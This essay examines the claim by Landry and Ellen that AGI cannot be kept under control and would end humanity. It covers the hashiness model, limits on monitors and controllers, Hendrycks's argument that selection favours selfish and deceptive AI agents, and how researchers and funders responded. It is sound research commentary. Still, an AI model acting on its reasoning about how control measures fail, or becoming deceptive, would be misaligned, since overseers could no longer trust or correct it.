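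Control over a system's parts doesn't have to get worse as the number of parts grows. Cancer is a loss of control over cells, and elephants don't get more of it than humans do, even though they have dozens of times as many cells and live for decades, because their bodies have stronger defences against it. But elephants evolved those defences because cancer kills elephants, whereas an AGI could survive the death of every human, so its designers would have to build in the protection for humans.

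### Would the machines' needs kill everyone?

Petillo considers it uncontroversial that machines and living things are incompatible, since making silicon wafers requires deadly chemicals and temperatures. Ellen adds that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, and that it does well with little oxygen and water.

However, machines that can tolerate a condition don't necessarily need it. Chip plants already keep their furnaces and toxic chemicals inside sealed equipment, in rooms where people work at about 21°C. The argument works only if altering the whole planet gives the machines an advantage over altering the inside of a building, and if the AGI can't prevent that planetary change.

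Growth in energy use is a more convincing threat than corrosion. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year from today's level, after about 325 years the waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 6°C even without feedbacks, which would be a disaster on the timescale Ellen has in mind, but only if nothing limited the growth.

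One LessWrong reader suggested that the machines could expand elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but those that stayed would save the resources needed to leave and would have the Earth's resources to themselves. This reply is fair if nothing controls the machine population, but that is the point in dispute. A central AI that controlled every factory could avoid building machines that settled on Earth.

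The same reader then asked why India still has cows, since most Hindus could eat them but have refrained for a very long time. Ellen answered that cows need nearly the same environment as people and are useful to them while alive. He added that some Indians do slaughter cows, and that Hinduism's roughly 4,000 years are short by evolutionary standards. He said restraint among machines would have to be almost universal to save us.

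Ellen's appeal to time is awkward because he also reports an estimate by Landry that AGI would wipe out whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. He can say that machines reproduce faster than people, but then the age of Hinduism isn't the relevant comparison. Restraint also doesn't have to be universal if the majority stops violators early. The example of the cows shows that a powerful species can leave a resource alone for centuries, but not that machines with no use for us would do the same.

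Another reader pointed out that an aligned superintelligence could understand this argument and shut itself down in time. Ellen didn't want to bet all life on Earth on that. A shutdown wouldn't contradict his claim, which is about AGI that persists in some form, but it would mean that building an AGI didn't have to end in extinction.

### How certain is "certain"?

Whether the chance of extinction approaches certainty depends on how the yearly risk changes. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over 1,000 years, whereas one that starts there and halves every year never totals more than 0.2 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent in the first year, half that figure in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total approaches certainty, but so slowly that it is only about 2 per cent after a billion years.

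Ellen and Landry therefore have to show that the yearly risk can't keep falling fast enough for the total risk to stay small. For the danger to matter within centuries, they also have to show that the yearly risk stays fairly high. If Landry's 500 years means a 99 per cent chance of extinction by then, the yearly risk must average about 0.9 per cent.

Ellen argues that selection among machines would be much faster than biological evolution because code copies itself almost instantly, machines could reproduce in days or months, and new variants could repurpose functions that people had already written. These reasons also apply to correction, since a repair can reach every machine as quickly as a harmful variant can.

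The risk might also fall because the AGI learns from its mistakes. A reply under Petillo's post denies this, arguing that learning reduces the number of unknown factors in ordinary engineering, but an AGI's learning keeps creating new ones. That could happen, but an AGI could also decide to change more slowly once it was good enough at what it did. Only the argument's disputed claim that control must fall short rules this out.

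Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in 2023. Because companies and armies compete, they will tend to copy the AI agents that perform best, and those may be selfish and deceptive. Hendrycks writes mainly about whole agents, while Ellen and Landry apply selection to every component, including components inside a single AI with no rivals. To counter these selection pressures, Hendrycks proposes designing the agents' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

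Kwa thought 99 per cent confidence in extinction was unreasonable because such countermeasures might be possible, and noted that respected scientists often get evolutionary arguments wrong. He is right on the present evidence. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect pressure towards harmful AI, and Ellen and Landry give reasons to think the pressure could also come from inside a machine, but even strong pressure may be resistible.

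### The hashiness model

The hashiness model is an attempt to prove that control must fall short, at least for a simplified machine. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Sandberg describes it as a study of binary functions, which turn one string of zeros and ones into another. Each function has a circuit complexity, roughly the number of elementary logic operations it needs, and a hashiness, how much it mixes information. One function represents the AGI, and the model is meant to determine when an alignment system can keep that function's output within a desired set and what resources that takes.

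Sandberg doesn't use parity as an example, but it shows how mixing affects control. A parity function reads, say, 100 bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so changing any single bit changes the output. A controller that sees 99 of the bits and sets the last one can still force whichever output it wants. But if one of those 99 bits is hidden and set by a coin toss, the controller does no better than chance, although it still sees the other 98. With mixing this heavy, a single hidden input is enough to remove control that would otherwise be complete.

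Cryptographic hash functions, which give the model its name, are harder to steer even with full information. The best known way to get a particular kind of output is usually to try one input after another. If one output in a million is safe, this takes about a million tries, but if half of them are safe, it takes about two. Ellen's account of the model includes both how close the AGI is to a cryptographic hash and how easy human-safe conditions are to hit. A theorem about real AGI would need an estimate of each, and a reason why designers couldn't build an AGI that mixed its inputs less.

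Ellen also argues that any control system inside an AGI must be simpler than the AGI. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that if one model is simpler than another by more than a fixed amount, the two must disagree on at least one input. If they always agreed, the simpler model's program would also compute the more complex function, so that function would be less complex than assumed. But a controller only has to recognise danger, not reproduce everything the AGI does, just as a smoke alarm detects a fire without modelling it. The theorem also doesn't establish that the input the models disagree on is dangerous or ever comes up.

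The 2025 AISC team, which included Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu, left open how the resources needed for control grow with the number of parts. If the growth is proportional, an AGI could keep up by devoting a constant share of its resources to control. But if each extra part doubles the resources needed, 30 more parts would multiply them by about a billion.

The organisation HΩ held the *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville in June 2025. The workshop listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron, but the paper does not appear to have come out. Sandberg's talk there, on theoretical limits to control, was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 theorem doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns whether programs stay safe when they change, not which changes spread or whether they kill anyone.

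A hashiness theorem, if proved, would establish only uncontainability. The project plan left proving convergence on extinction to later work, which would have to show that the feedback favouring machine-friendly conditions is strong enough to overcome whatever control remains. In July 2025, Ellen's definition of the field, *Limits to Control*, still described researchers as "aiming to discover and verify" both the uncontrollable dynamics and the impossibility theorems.

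## Whether to settle solvability first, and why most alignment researchers do not

Even without accepting Landry's argument, one can think that researchers should check whether AGI can stay safe at all. Ellen grants that the problem could be solvable but very hard, as flight was. He objects that nobody knows whether it is solvable, and that alignment researchers have spent two decades working as if they knew it was.

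Ellen quotes Yampolskiy's claim that computer scientists normally show that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. He also cites people who worked for decades or centuries towards impossible goals. Leonardo da Vinci was already mocking people seeking perpetual motion in 1494. The mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to put all of mathematics on provably secure foundations, declared in 1930, "We must know. We will know!" By then Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem, and Hilbert's programme could not succeed as originally conceived. Ellen adds that people can't use trial and error to find out whether AGI alignment is solvable, because they wouldn't survive a failed attempt.

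Sometimes Ellen asks only for a hedge. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety research, had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical work that assumes a solution exists. He suggested that it could spend a few million investigating the possibility that none exists before it spent hundreds of millions more. At other times he makes a stronger claim that is much harder to defend, which is that people need to know whether any AGI could stay safe before anyone tries to build a safe one.

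### Do computer scientists check first?

Computer scientists often ask how hard a problem's worst cases are, but they rarely give up when the answer is discouraging. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this result and, in the same paper, presented a program that verifies such properties anyway. They used it on networks from a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft.

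Impossibility theorems can also help people who keep working on a problem. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement among a network of computers if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. Engineers responded by weakening the requirements and adding timeouts or random choices, and databases spread over many machines now reach agreement routinely. A theorem about AGI could be useful in the same way. If it held only for machines that reproduce without people, for instance, designers would know to avoid building such machines.

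Solvability is also hard to study separately from attempts at a solution. Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of heat engines in 1824 because he wanted to know how much better steam engines could get, and Gödel came upon incompleteness while working on part of Hilbert's programme. Researchers who want to know which harmful effects a control system will miss can learn a lot from building one.

Repeated failure can justify giving up on a problem without proof that it is unsolvable. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, after centuries of failed attempts but decades before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. The failure to solve alignment so far is weak evidence that it is unsolvable, because researchers have worked on it for only two decades, and for most of that time they were few and had no advanced AI to study.

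Ellen's claim that there is no second chance is stronger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results predict what the AI would do in that situation. The paper warns that the errors in such research may be systematic, so that many studies together could make a dangerous AI look safe. But it calls alignment "unsolved", not unsolvable. Theorists have a similar problem with testing, because nobody can build an AGI to check whether the premises of an impossibility proof hold for it. Ellen's answer is to take the premises from physical laws already tested on other things.

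#### Is partial success worth having?

Work towards an impossible goal can still be useful, just as reducing friction gives engineers better bearings even though perpetual motion is impossible. Whether this is true of alignment research depends on which impossibility claim is right. If nobody can guarantee safety but good work makes disaster less likely, the work is plainly worth doing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7 per cent. If Ellen and Landry are right that extinction is certain in the end, alignment can only delay it, though a delay of a century would still matter a great deal to everyone alive today.

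Großmann agrees that restricted alignment problems are solvable and that alignment research has value, but he doubts that nearly perfect alignment is good enough. At one failure per million uses, a billion uses produce a thousand failures, and AI systems that copy themselves could spread each failure. This objection is serious if a single failure can kill everyone, but weaker if most failures are survivable, because people can then learn from them, as they do with aircraft.

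### What a check would be worth

Kwa put the chance that Landry's writing is crankery at over 90 per cent. Ellen replied that even at 95 per cent, people should ask what the remaining 5 per cent is worth, given how much their plans would change if they discovered that alignment can't work. That is a reasonable question, and a rough calculation helps answer it.

Assume that if the problem is unsolvable and developers go ahead, everyone dies. The value of checking, as a share of the stakes, is then

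P(unsolvable) × P(convincing proof, if unsolvable) × P(developers stop, given the proof).

With invented figures of 10 per cent, 5 per cent and 20 per cent, this comes to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or a thousandth of the stakes. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million lives in expectation. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent, which is closer to Ellen's view, gives about 0.01. So a sceptic's and a believer's estimates can differ by only a factor of ten, and both people may think a few million dollars well spent. The sceptic should still compare this spending with other uses of the money. Spending the same sum on slowing AI would be twice as good if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points.

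The calculation changes if alignment researchers stop work while they wait for the answer. Suppose stopping adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction if alignment is solvable. The sceptic then expects to lose 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the stakes, nine times the check's value to them. The believer expects to lose only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, about a hundredth of the check's value to them. A hedge can therefore make sense to both, but unless AI developers also agree to wait, settling solvability first makes sense only to someone who already thinks alignment is probably unsolvable.

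Money for studying whether alignment is impossible also needn't go to Landry. Kwa thought that if alignment is impossible, it is probably for a completely different reason than Landry's.

### How researchers received Landry's argument

The best-known rejection came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. Ellen had published a post about how hard it was to get researchers to listen to Landry. Ellen admitted that some of Landry's answers in their first three-hour call had sounded like "a word salad", and that he had since tried to write seven summaries. Christiano followed the links in the post to an essay in which Landry likened his method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why some equations have no general formula for their solutions.

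Christiano wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Kwa later cited the remark in a dispute about AISC's funding. Christiano had qualified it in the original comment, saying that he had only read lightly, that the scientific community might have a blind spot, and that the next step was probably a clearer explanation. He was also "very much in the market" for a real argument of this type.

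Christiano objected that Landry claimed to know with complete certainty that alignment is completely impossible, which Christiano thought would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion. He also said that the essay invoked theorems such as Rice's without doing any mathematics with them. He added that its point about nobody being able to foresee an AI's long-run effects applies equally to having a child, which people don't consider unacceptable.

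Ellen answered that a child needs the same air, water and temperatures as everyone else, whereas an AGI's hardware does not. This difference is real but matters only if control over the hardware fails. He also argued that mathematicians in Hilbert's circle would have dismissed an outline of Gödel's theorem just as quickly. The history doesn't support him very well. John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's programme, saw the importance of Gödel's result at the conference where it was announced and derived a further theorem from it within months.

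Ellen's complaint about double standards is stronger. Christiano once wrote that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment, and readers accepted this without a proof. In *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, Ellen observes that researchers usually assert solvability in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, for example that humans are generally intelligent and can align with other humans. That analogy is weak because humans depend on each other and on the same environment.

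#### Who has to prove what

Kwa argued that people who claim a scientific result have to communicate it clearly and in a standard way. Otherwise anyone could write something inscrutable and then complain that critics hadn't understood it. Kwa said he would need to read a 517-page book of metaphysics to follow Landry on his own terms, and that the book uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in nonstandard senses. He scanned a shorter version and couldn't make sense of it. He also read about 50 pages of Landry's articles, which he found reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident.

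Ellen accepted part of this. He and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead of "proof", and he agrees that it would be unreasonable to make alignment researchers learn Landry's notation. But he thinks anyone who wants to build AGI has the burden of first showing that it will stay safe.

Both are right, because they are talking about different claims. A company that wants to run a machine that might kill everyone should have to show that it won't, and a theorist who says no such machine can ever be safe should have to show that. If neither succeeds, people still don't know whether AGI can be safe. That is a good reason not to build it yet, but it doesn't support Landry's claim that AGI can never be safe.

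Ellen also asks why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Ellen says Sandberg spent six hours discussing the argument with Landry before they started to formalise part of it. Sandberg's involvement is good evidence that the subject contains a question worth studying, but collaborating on a toy model doesn't commit Sandberg to Landry's conclusion. Bushnaq, who was still unconvinced after long discussions with Ellen, thought "crank" was perhaps needlessly harsh but pointed in roughly the right direction.

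#### Checking a proof by computer

Much of this dispute is about whether anyone should spend months on an unfamiliar argument by an author they don't trust. AI has probably made that problem easier, because AI systems can now write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Landry or Sandberg stated a precise theorem, other researchers could find out with fairly little effort whether the conclusion followed from the premises, however strange the author's prose or reputation.

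But Lean can't check whether the premises are true of real machines. Vassilev's theorem could pass a check in Lean, and his conclusion about guardrails still wouldn't follow from it. Ellen says Landry's reasoning has to build on premises from physics, whereas P versus NP is purely mathematical. So the first two of Ellen's three steps, the definitions and the empirical rules, would still be the hard part.

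### Grants and AI Safety Camp

Funders have already made a small version of Ellen's hedge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $170,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn for "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs". Ellen describes a grant of the same size for Landry's work and cites it as a sign that some evaluators took it seriously. Some probably did, but the fund's process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant is weak evidence of what the group thought on average. In the same round, the fund recommended $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

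The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp (AISC), including $110,000 that depended on matching donations. The money was for the camp as a whole, not specifically for work premised on alignment being impossible. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* explains that Ellen coordinates the projects on stopping or pausing AI, while another organiser handles conceptual and technical safety research.

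Other funders have been less willing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, assessed the camp's 2023 programme for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, and recommended against funding it. His reasons were mostly about the quality of the projects. He later explained that almost none of the research directions or project leaders excited him, and that the leaders seemed much worse than in earlier years. According to Ellen, he also said he wasn't very interested in the area called "do not build uncontrollable AI".

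During a later funding appeal, around the start of 2025, Habryka wrote that his primary reason for not supporting the camp was that Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end". When Ellen asked for specifics, Habryka said Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments and confidently stating things that were wrong. He denied that Ellen's political messaging was the problem and said he found "stop AI" a reasonable position.

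Linda Linsefors, who started the camp with Ellen, answered that Ellen hadn't accepted any project she herself would have rejected, and that the project leaders worked with little involvement from the organisers. Bushnaq also leaned towards supporting the camp again, despite his view of Landry's argument. Their replies are a fair defence of the camp, but they don't strengthen the impossibility argument.

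### How many researchers disagree?

Most of the direct evidence that alignment researchers reject the argument comes from forum comments. The commenters are few, they chose to take part, and some had read very little of Landry. But Ellen also says that he and Landry had one-on-one exchanges with dozens of people in AI safety, and that most were immediately sceptical.

Surveys reach more people but mostly don't measure views on solvability. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally don't think current research is on track to solve alignment, but someone could agree with that and still believe that a solution exists. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in general, rather than alignment researchers specifically. *Community polls on alignment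 controversies II*, which polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers, reports that people its organisers talk to have very different intuitions about where the field stands.

Some prominent researchers speak as if the problem can be solved. Transformer quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Linsefors, who has worked closely with Ellen for years, thinks alignment is "probably technically possible", but isn't sure. This evidence makes it reasonable to conclude that most researchers reject the impossibility claim, but it doesn't support a percentage.

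Researchers can reject Landry's argument and still take impossibility results into account. Großmann cites a 2026 conference paper by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and others, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Results like this rule out relying on one particular method, and alignment researchers can use them to choose better ones.

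### Slowing AI without an impossibility proof

Many people who want to slow or stop AI don't think alignment is impossible. In a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Linsefors supports slowing down because she thinks even a solvable problem needs more time.

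This weakens one reason for settling solvability first. If developers can be persuaded to stop because nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe, they don't need a proof that nobody ever will. A proof would matter more for how long the halt lasts. The institute's halt would end when someone found a solution, while Ellen's would have to be permanent.

Großmann opposes making everything depend on a solution to alignment. He warns that waiting for one that may never come could delay measures people already need, such as making institutions more resilient to harm from AI. Waiting for a proof that no solution exists could delay them too.
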